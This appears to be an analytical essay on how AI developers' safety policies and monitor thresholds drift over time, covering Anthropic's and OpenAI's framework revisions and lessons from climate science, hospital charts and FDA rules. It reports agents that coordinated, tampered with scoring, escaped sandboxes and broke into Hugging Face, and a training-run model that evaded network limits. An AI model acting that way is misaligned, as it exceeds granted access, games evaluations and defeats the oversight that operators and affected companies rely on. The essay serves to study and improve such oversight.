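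Dates alone would make this test unreliable. Suppose that competitors release important models at random times, on average once a month. The chance that at least one release falls in the month before any given revision is

1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63.

Nearly two thirds of revisions would seem to follow a competitive event even if no company ever reacted to one. The researchers would have to check whether revisions follow releases more often than ordinary dates do. They could also look at the reasons companies give. These are easier to find but may be incomplete or flattering to the company.

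Barkett and colleagues also suggest studying the public statements of people who have left AI companies, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. Several of these accounts describe standards slipping as deployments passed without visible trouble. The accounts are first-hand, but people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the staff. The Challenger inquiry had a similar problem when it called only the engineers who had opposed the launch.

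### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The clearest change of wording is in the policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

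Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case of its own, and Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them. Neither commitment would apply in a close race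 with one careless competitor.

Anthropic's stated reason is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account the change responded to competition it expected. The permissive wording and the provisions about competitors are what Barkett and colleagues predicted under normalization.

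But the change fits Vaughan's theory poorly. The people she described had come to believe that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic still publishes the stricter recommendations, and it promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. It seems to have withdrawn its earlier promise without changing its view of the danger. Barkett and colleagues contrast normalization with the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision makers knowingly weigh a safety rule against its costs. Anthropic's decision was a calculation, though calling it "amoral" would be unfair, since the company's argument is about reducing risk to the world. Their test can't distinguish such a calculation from normalization, because it counts any revision that follows competition as normalization.

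The date of a policy change can also mislead researchers about its cause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, says that its author had been "pushing for this change for about a year", so a search for a triggering event in January or February 2026 would have started too late. The post also says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts, a reason unrelated to competitors.

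The earlier commitment is still easy to find. Anthropic (2026) lists the old versions with dated notes on its policy page and acknowledges in the introduction to version 3.0 that its approach has changed. It provides marked-up comparisons for some of the smaller revisions, but not for version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite.

### Smaller changes to the same policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8. The company issued four versions in the policy's first 29 months and five in the next four and a half months. The table lists some of the main changes and the reasons Anthropic gave in its notes. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards for models that could, for example, help people who have basic training make biological weapons.

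| Date | Change | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Rushed tests are worse tests | Looser |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate and survive on its own leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability would not require ASL-3 | Looser |
| March 2025 | A new threshold for models that could help state weapons programs | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Stricter |
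| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders | None in the dated note | Looser |
| February 2026 | The commitment to pause depends on competitors | A pause by one developer could make the world less safe | Looser |
| February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals | To explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks | Stricter |
| April 2026 | A trust that helps govern the company can request outside review of Risk Reports | None in the dated note | Stricter |

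Four of these changes loosened the policy and three tightened it, so the list doesn't show a policy that only gets weaker. Only one of the stated reasons concerns competitors. The count depends on how the changes are divided, and losing the unconditional pause matters more than most of the other changes.

The change to the testing interval looks most like the shuttle reviews. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, disclosed this, and then doubled the interval from three months to six. It said the delay had produced better tests, which is plausible, but a three-day delay is not by itself a reason to add three months. The revised policy also requires tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) has grown fourfold, so a large jump in capability should trigger tests before the six months are up.

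Anthropic faced a harder case in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold in its old policy. A model would cross it by being able to fully automate the work of entry-level AI researchers, and Anthropic would then have to argue in detail that the model was not dangerously misaligned. The company decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose extra scrutiny when a measurement became unclear, which is the opposite of what NASA did with the foam.

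Version 3.0 was released two weeks later without that threshold. Anthropic now requires an argument about sabotage once AI systems have enough access and autonomy to make sabotage plausible. Its threshold for AI research is now a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. The new thresholds may be better, but Anthropic uses them in its Risk Reports, so the public may never learn when a Claude model crossed the old one.

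Several of the new safeguards also compare each period only with the one before it. Risk Reports must describe changes since the previous report, and the change log records differences from the previous version. An outside reviewer will check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but the policy limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

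### OpenAI's thresholds and its clause on competitors

OpenAI's corresponding policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), ties some of its thresholds to fixed dates. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. For AI research, OpenAI compares the model's effect with how its researchers worked in 2024. These fixed dates protect against baseline creep, because every new model could look like a small step if it were compared with last year's chatbot.

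The safeguards have a less stable reference point. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable protections, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm the release rigorously. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the provision as a response to shifts among leading developers, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it.

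The last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to the behaviour of a less careful competitor. The condition about overall risk offers limited protection, because OpenAI would judge its own change against a level of risk that the competitor's release has already raised. Suppose five developers each drop a safeguard, and each adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a severe accident. Each could truthfully call its own contribution small, though together they would have added a full percentage point. The public acknowledgement is a better safeguard, because it would leave a dated record of the old standard and the new one.

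By Barkett and colleagues' test, OpenAI's clause counts towards normalization. Anthropic's version 3.0 goes further in the same direction because it withdrew a commitment in anticipation of competitors' actions, without requiring a competitor to act first as OpenAI's clause does.

Other parts of the 2025 revision are harder to classify. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it did not meet the new definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no practical role. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, grants that one could call these levels non-functional but defends keeping them. It objects more strongly to the loss of "unknown unknowns", which had a dedicated workstream in OpenAI's earlier beta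 framework. In the critic's view, OpenAI's new method is to revise the framework once such dangers become known.

The revision also began requiring safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, but only at the High level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, points out that no other category triggers such safeguards.

In 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards a model at its Critical level would need. It said it would "halt further development" of any model that reached that level until it had specified the safeguards, and it expected to update its safety framework before any model got there. On August 7, 2026, it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still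 rewriting the framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, describes a partial halt in which some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the new requirements amounted to a standard for Critical models. OpenAI was writing that standard under poor conditions for setting a limit, because it already had the model and delays were already costing it a great deal.

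Still, the rewrite followed new information about safety and made the requirements stricter, so the test suggests learning in this case. The old framework also remained accessible. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to company policies, recorded in August that OpenAI had replaced the framework among the featured links on its safety page. But when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, it linked to the framework's 2025 announcement.

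### Whether anyone accepted earlier warnings

The other development behind OpenAI's new requirements was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI had given many agents cybersecurity tasks in separate sandboxes, or closed testing environments. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. According to The Indian Express, a review by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research found that agents had communicated with one another, divided up the work and tried to interfere with the scoring. Agents also reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

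Vaughan's account fits only if someone at OpenAI saw an earlier sign of this behaviour, judged it acceptable and approved further runs. OpenAI's August post describes no such decision, but that is weak evidence that there was none, since a company has little reason to disclose one. The public accounts do not establish whether anyone made such a decision.

OpenAI was not watching closely enough to see every warning sign. It had focused its monitoring on the internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. This looks more like overlooking a danger than getting used to it.

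In its 2025 framework, published 15 months before the incident, OpenAI warned in general terms that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. NASA similarly had a rule against debris while foam was falling. Unlike OpenAI, NASA also had a record of foam strikes that its reviewers had examined and accepted.

Internal records could still contain evidence of normalization. If staff left evaluations unmonitored because earlier ones had passed without trouble, they were relying on a record that could not have shown trouble, because nobody had checked the earlier ones either. In late September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour. It would help to know when each happened, who first noticed it and what they decided. An escape that staff logged in the spring and closed as harmless would resemble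 the O-ring record much more closely than anything in the August post.

### Precautions that nobody had adopted

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a simpler explanation in an essay for their project AI as Normal Technology. They argue that OpenAI did not use known control methods that would have prevented the incident, and that existing norms of organizational governance would also have prevented it. They write that they were previously "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions".

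This would mean that no standard had eroded, although that is an inference from their argument. Unlike NASA, a company that had never properly isolated its agents would have had no strict requirement to depart from. Its problem would be negligence or haste.

Barkett and colleagues offer a possible reply. When a technology has no mature standard, they write, industry practice becomes the baseline, so conduct that would be deviant in an older industry is normal. Unmonitored agents with a possible route to the internet would then be a departure from computer security standards even if OpenAI had never promised anything better. This reply makes the theory very hard to refute, because a company that lowers its standards and one that never had any would both count as examples. Vaughan's theory is more specific, since it requires the group itself to have expected something better.

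OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the share of tool-using runs it monitored in each quarter before July 2026. A falling share would suggest drift, and a share that had always been low would support Narayanan and Kapoor. The share may also have stayed the same while the agents became much better at breaking out. In that case, the old level of protection would have become inadequate because the models had changed, even though nobody had lowered a standard or failed to set one.

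Narayanan and Kapoor's reading seems to fit the public evidence on the Hugging Face incident better than the shuttle comparison does. It doesn't explain Anthropic's policy, where the company withdrew a written commitment.

### The pauses, and events since October

A company that had become comfortable with these risks would be unlikely to stop work over them. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In its own post, however,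 it gave the incident as one of two reasons for urgency.

On September 20, a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That article, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarizes *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November statement on safety policy.

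These decisions required sacrifices, which counts against the idea that OpenAI treats every warning as normal. They are weaker evidence about how it treats ambiguous warnings. NASA also stopped flights for clear threats in the years when it accepted O-ring erosion, and its response to the heavy foam damage on STS-87 only brought shedding back to the usual level. OpenAI's requirements once work resumed are therefore more informative than the pause.

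On that point the record is fairly good. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, from October 30. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test, because engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it has to catch. The September escape was a better test. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. The escape also showed that the isolation had failed again. OpenAI has also built a control that, according to IT之家, can stop a model's output in research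 runs within 35 seconds of an order.

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated the new model Critical and the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High. OpenAI plans to extend access to all approved customers in the same program within weeks. In April 2025, its rule was to stop developing a model that reached Critical until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Outside customers were using a Critical model ninety days after OpenAI first suspected that a model had reached that level.

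The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, and a tool that finds flaws before criminals do is clearly useful. Raising the rating was also the more candid choice. But as with the reclassified O-ring joint, a stricter label is reassuring only if practices change with it. OpenAI did impose new controls on its Critical models, and outsiders will have to judge whether they are sufficient.

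Some outsiders may soon be able to do so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such access runs against the erosion of oversight that Barkett and colleagues describe, though the assessments had only just begun and OpenAI had chosen to allow them.

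### No public series of alarm limits

All of this evidence concerns written policies, capability thresholds and responses to incidents. The worry about baseline creep is more specifically about whether a monitor's alarm limit changes with each update.

OpenAI's August post gives one of the more detailed public descriptions of such a monitor. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token (the small units of text it produces) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

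These are limits on how long people may take to respond. The post does not give the score at which a classifier raises a concern, the rate of false alarms that OpenAI accepts, or how either changed between models. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does not set an alarm limit for a monitor either. Without alarm limits from successive updates, readers cannot use either document to confirm or rule out baseline creep.

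The missing figures matter especially for OpenAI's first layer, because it uses the same type of classifier that Shire and Kim found could miss its target by a wide margin after a model update. OpenAI probably has to reset its thresholds when it changes a model, and doing so may be proper. To check whether the resets had together made the monitor more lenient, an outsider would need the thresholds from before and after each update and the results of applying both to the same stored activity.

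## Rules for moving a baseline without losing the old one

Climate scientists replace their main baseline every ten years but keep an older one, so that the replacements don't hide long-term warming. They also routinely publish before-and-after comparisons, which are missing for AI developers' alarm limits.

### Two baselines for the weather

A forecaster who calls a month warmer than normal is comparing it with a climate normal, an average over 30 years. The World Meteorological Organization used to define normals over periods that didn't overlap, such as 1931 to 1960 and 1961 to 1990. In 2015, a forecaster following this rule was still using an average that had ended 25 years earlier. The organization's congress then redefined the normal as the most recent 30-year period ending in a year that ends in 0, so it now moves forward every decade. The congress also kept 1961 to 1990 as the standard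 reference period for assessing long-term climate change.

The reason for moving the normal, according to WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate*, is that a recent average better reflects the changing climate and its influence on everyday weather. The cost of moving it is easy to see in a single month. January 2021 was 0.24°C above the 1991–2020 normal but 0.43°C above the 1981–2010 normal, according to TEXMIN's *Change of reference period for climate data*, which describes the switch at Europe's Copernicus climate service. If T is the month's temperature and N is a normal, the gap between the two figures is

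(T − N_old) − (T − N_new) = N_new − N_old = 0.43 − 0.24 = 0.19°C.

The month's own temperature cancels out, so the 0.19°C is how far the baseline moved. Anyone who knows that number can convert a figure from one baseline to the other.

Even this number understates the change in the climate. The two normals share the 20 years from 1991 to 2010, so the update only replaced 1981–1990 with 2011–2020. Since a third of the years changed, the baseline moved by a third of the difference between those two decades. Januaries were therefore about 0.57°C warmer in the later decade than in the earlier one. A monitor with a rolling 30-day window hides change in the same way, since each daily step replaces only one day in 30.

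WMO also uses a pre-industrial baseline for the Paris Agreement's temperature targets, as Meteorological Technology International's *NOAA updates US climate normals to 1991-2020 baseline period* explains. NOAA, the US government's climate agency, has ten overlapping sets of normals, from 1901–1930 to 1991–2020. PreventionWeb's *The new U.S. Climate Normals are here* includes NOAA's comparison of all ten with one fixed twentieth-century average, so readers can see how far each normal has moved without adding up the changes from one set to the next.

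Moving a baseline is easier for climate scientists than for AI developers in two respects. Climate scientists can calculate an average for any past period from stored readings, whereas an AI company has to run a new agent on old tasks to learn how it behaves on them. Re-baselining a monitor also usually moves the alarm limit, while updating a climate normal doesn't give anyone permission to do anything.

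### When a hospital may redraw its limits

Hospitals in England have a similar problem with control charts, which plot a measure over time, such as patients' average length of stay, between two limits calculated from the measure's ordinary variation. A point outside the limits suggests a real change. If a hospital improves its service, the old limits no longer describe it, and someone has to decide when to calculate new ones.

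NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) uses dice rolls to show the danger of moving a baseline too late or too soon. The scores represent successful treatments, so higher is better. The first 15 came from an ordinary six-sided die. The next 12 had 20 added to each roll, to imitate a successful new treatment. The last three came from a die with only the numbers 4, 5 and 6, with 10 added to each roll, to imitate a second change that made things worse.

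An analyst nicknamed Reluctant never recalculates the limits. The usual formula for such charts shows why this is a mistake. It sets the limits at

average ± 2.66 × (average change from one point to the next).

Two rolls of a fair die differ by 1.94 on average, so the limits for the first period should be about 3.5 ± 5.2, or −1.7 to 8.7. The last three scores lie between 14 and 16, which still looks like a large improvement on the old chart, even though results have fallen by more than a third since the first new treatment. Limits based on the second period would be about 23.5 ± 5.2, or 18.3 to 28.7. All three scores would fall below those limits, so Reluctant misses the deterioration by keeping the old ones.

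Another analyst, Shifty, recalculates the limits after only four points of the new treatment, without asking the staff who introduced it. Four points are too few to estimate the normal variation well. Shifty's chart signals a change in weeks 22, 25 and 27, although nothing about the dice has changed.

NHS England and NHS Improvement describe a model analyst, named Measured, who recalculates a chart's limits only when the chart shows a statistically significant improvement or deterioration, someone can identify a real change in the process that caused it, and the change has lasted for an appropriate number of data points. The new limits then start from the date of the change. Otherwise, the analyst leaves the limits alone and keeps measuring. Analysts should also mark each change on the chart, so that staff have a "memory of changes" and don't repeat interventions that failed.

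These questions would have helped the invented company with the AI agent. Its first update added only four flags in 10,000 runs, which could easily have been chance, so the company would have stopped at the first question and kept its alarm limit at 2.5. The second update would then have set off the alarm. With a million runs, the first update would have raised the count from 2,000 flags to 2,400, a difference far too large for chance, and the company would have had to look for a cause.

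The third question is harder for an AI company, because its system may not stay the same long enough. If the company plots one point a week and wants 12 points before it recalculates, it needs almost three months. By then it may have updated the agent again.

A more serious limitation is that the questions do not distinguish improvement from deterioration. If a hospital closes a ward and waiting times double, the change is significant, has a known cause and will probably last. All three answers are yes, so the analyst may redraw the limits around the longer waits. The new limits would describe the service correctly, but they would not show that the waits are acceptable. The guide's charts can avoid this confusion by showing a separate target, and NHS England and NHS Improvement advise analysts to tell decision makers when a service will not reliably meet it. An AI monitor could likewise show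 one line for what the current version usually does and another for the most the company is willing to tolerate, and re-baselining would move only the first.

### Terms agreed before the update

Hospital analysts answer the three questions after they have seen the data, so they can pick convenient answers. A regulator can reduce this problem by making a company commit beforehand. FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, suggested this approach for medical AI. FDA has since issued formal guidance on what it calls predetermined change control plans.

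Until then, the FDA had typically approved only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. A manufacturer that retrained one would probably have needed another review. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would specify performance objectives and a change protocol in advance, then follow them when making changes. It would also have to validate each change and monitor the software's performance in real use.

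A minimum performance level set in advance can serve as a fixed baseline. If a program that detects cancer on scans starts with a sensitivity of 0.90, a promise to keep it at 0.85 or above limits the total loss to 0.05, however many updates follow. This minimum becomes too lenient once the program improves, as did the simulated policy that compared every version only with the original. A manufacturer could avoid that by promising to raise the minimum after each confirmed improvement.

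FDA also separated three kinds of modification, which affect a baseline differently. The first, such as retraining a program on more scans of the same type, may change its performance, but the old test cases still apply. The second changes the inputs, for example by adding blood-oxygen readings to a program that had used only heart-rate data. The old cases may lack those readings, in which case they can't be used to test the new version as it will run in practice. The third changes the intended use, as when a manufacturer extends a program from adults to children. The old cases can still show whether the program has become worse for adults, but the manufacturer needs a new baseline for children.

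A new release of an AI agent may combine all three kinds of change. The company could still separate their effects by testing the retrained model with the old tools on the old tasks before changing anything else.

### Measuring old models on new tests

Sometimes the test has to change. METR, one of the organizations that reviewed the Hugging Face incident, estimates an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR introduced a new set of tasks and re-measured earlier models on it. If it had tested only new models on the new tasks, nobody could have told how much of any rise in time horizon came from better models and how much from different tasks.

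In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its analysis and stated the effect on its past results. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, enough to turn five hours into four. Comparing a new model's corrected figure with an old model's uncorrected one would understate the progress between them.

When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care revises published statistics, its policy is to explain the reason for the change and its size, compare the original and revised figures directly, and look for ways to keep the series consistent over time. An AI company could apply the same policy to its monitors by publishing the old flag rate, the new one and the reason for the difference.

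An operator can re-measure the old model only while it still runs. If the operator rents the model from a vendor, it may lose access when the vendor retires it. It would then have only the old model's stored outputs, which it could score again with a new filter, but it couldn't test the old model on new tasks.

### A definition from outside the company

All these methods work only if everyone counts the same events, but AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to report. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes the likely result, in which one company reports a "safety anomaly", another calls a similar event a cyber incident and a third treats it as a by-product of research. A company could appear to become safer by renaming what its agents do.

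On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offered a common definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. (A recent executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing the closed environments where developers test AI models.

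The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep humans in control. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The document also defines a control near miss, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes as an event that stopped short of an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

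The near-miss category could help companies avoid the mistake NASA reviewers made when they counted damaged but successful flights as evidence of safety. Under a shared definition, a company can't classify an agent's failed escape as an ordinary success without departing from a published standard. The practices also encourage companies to report near misses to NIST and NSA, which could give outsiders a record that covers several developers.

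But the definition still depends on each operator's rules. Suppose a company forbids its agents to contact outside servers, and ten agents do so in a month. If the company rewrites the task to permit outside contact, ten agents can do the same thing the next month and the company will have no incidents to report. The agencies partly address this by including "implicit" policies, which might catch an action that the operator obviously never intended. But someone still has to decide what was implicit, and that person will probably work for the company. To make the counts comparable, a company would have to keep every version of its permissions and count incidents under both the old version and the new one.

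Actions that result from an attacker's prompt injection don't count as control incidents. This exclusion helps separate causes, but a count of control incidents will miss the weakness that Rehberger thought companies were learning to tolerate. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, makes a similar objection. It adds that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions between July and October 2026, while its author counted more than 80. He has a commercial interest in the subject and may have used a broader definition. The difference still shows why a trend in incidents means little unless they are counted by the same person or under the same rule throughout.

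Test conditions also have to stay the same. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so Eurasia Review warns against treating the figure as a failure rate for commercial products. If next year's tests use stronger barriers and the figure falls to 2%, the drop won't show that the agents have become more obedient.

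After an incident, the agencies want the developer to verify its controls before it restarts the agent. One suggested method is to replay the recorded incident and check that the new controls would have caught it, as OpenAI did with the July activity. According to National Law Review, the developer should also document its decision and the remaining risk it has accepted. Someone looking for drift could then read these documents together and see whether the accepted risk had grown with each restart.

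### Five safeguards and their weaknesses

An AI company could combine these fields' methods into five safeguards. The table matches each safeguard to the kind of drift it could catch. Most of the pairings are inferences, since nobody seems to have tested the whole set on AI monitors.

| Safeguard | Drift it could catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed anchor | Small losses that add up because staff compare each version only with the last | The tests become too easy or stop resembling real use |
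| A period in which staff measure the old and new versions together | Changes in the test or filter that look like changes in the agent | The old version no longer runs, or the period is too short |
| A limit on total change | A rise that staff can see but keep accepting | Managers waive the limit or raise it |
| A stated reason for each reset | Resets out of habit, and later forgetting of why they happened | Staff can find a plausible reason for almost anything |
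| Approval by someone who gains nothing from the release | Decisions made under schedule or commercial pressure | The approver sees only what the developer chooses to show |

An anchor can quickly become less useful as models improve. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few tasks are long enough to separate the best models. A monitor's stored tasks could develop the same problem. If every new agent completes them without a flag, they can still reveal a serious failure on easy work, but they can't show whether the agent is behaving worse on hard work.

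The company then needs harder tasks, and it can keep the old series going by testing one version on both sets. Suppose that the flag rate on the old tasks rose from 2.0 for version 1 to 3.0 for version 5. The company introduces new tasks, on which version 5 has a rate of 4.0 and version 9 has a rate of 5.0. The total change is about

(3.0 / 2.0) × (5.0 / 4.0) = 1.875,

or a rise of nearly 88%. Someone who looked only at the new tasks would see a rise of 25%. The calculation assumes that a change in behaviour has a proportional effect on both sets, which may be roughly true for similar tasks and badly wrong for very different ones.

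Each link also adds some error. If every link has an independent random error of 5%, four links together have an error of about 10%, because independent errors partly cancel. But if a company repeatedly chooses new tasks that happen to flatter its agent by 5%, the bias compounds to about 19% over four links:

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19.

That would be baseline creep in the anchor itself. Letting someone outside the product team choose the new tasks would reduce the danger.

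A limit on total change is simpler. The invented company could require a full investigation if the flag rate on its stored tasks rises more than 50% above the original 2.0, which puts the limit at 3.0. The first two updates, at 2.4 and 2.88, would pass, but the third, at 3.46, would require an investigation.

Mulloy's repeated waivers of the O-ring launch constraint suggest that such a limit isn't enough by itself. A company could require each waiver to be signed by someone senior, to expire after a set period, and to state the total rise since the first version. The company could still waive the limit repeatedly, but each waiver would show that total and who signed it.

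A written reason is most useful if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose flags per 1,000 runs have risen from 2.0 to 5.0, and the product team explains that the agent now takes 20 actions per run instead of 10. If longer runs were the full explanation, flags per action would not have changed. But flags rose from 0.2 to 0.25 per 1,000 actions, a 25% increase that longer runs don't explain. NASA's reviewers gave a reason every time they accepted foam loss, but they often didn't check it this way. A dated reason would also help outsiders apply Barkett and colleagues' test of whether a company is responding to safety evidence or to competitors.

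Choosing who approves the reset may be the hardest part to get right. The US practices include independent external auditors but leave the decision to start or resume work to the developer's leadership, who usually have the most to gain from a release. Even an independent approver can fail if they receive only a summary comparing the new version with the last one, much like the single chart on the seals that reached NASA headquarters. Whoever approves a reset for an AI monitor should therefore receive the original baseline and the results on the stored tasks, and should be able to order another test before signing.
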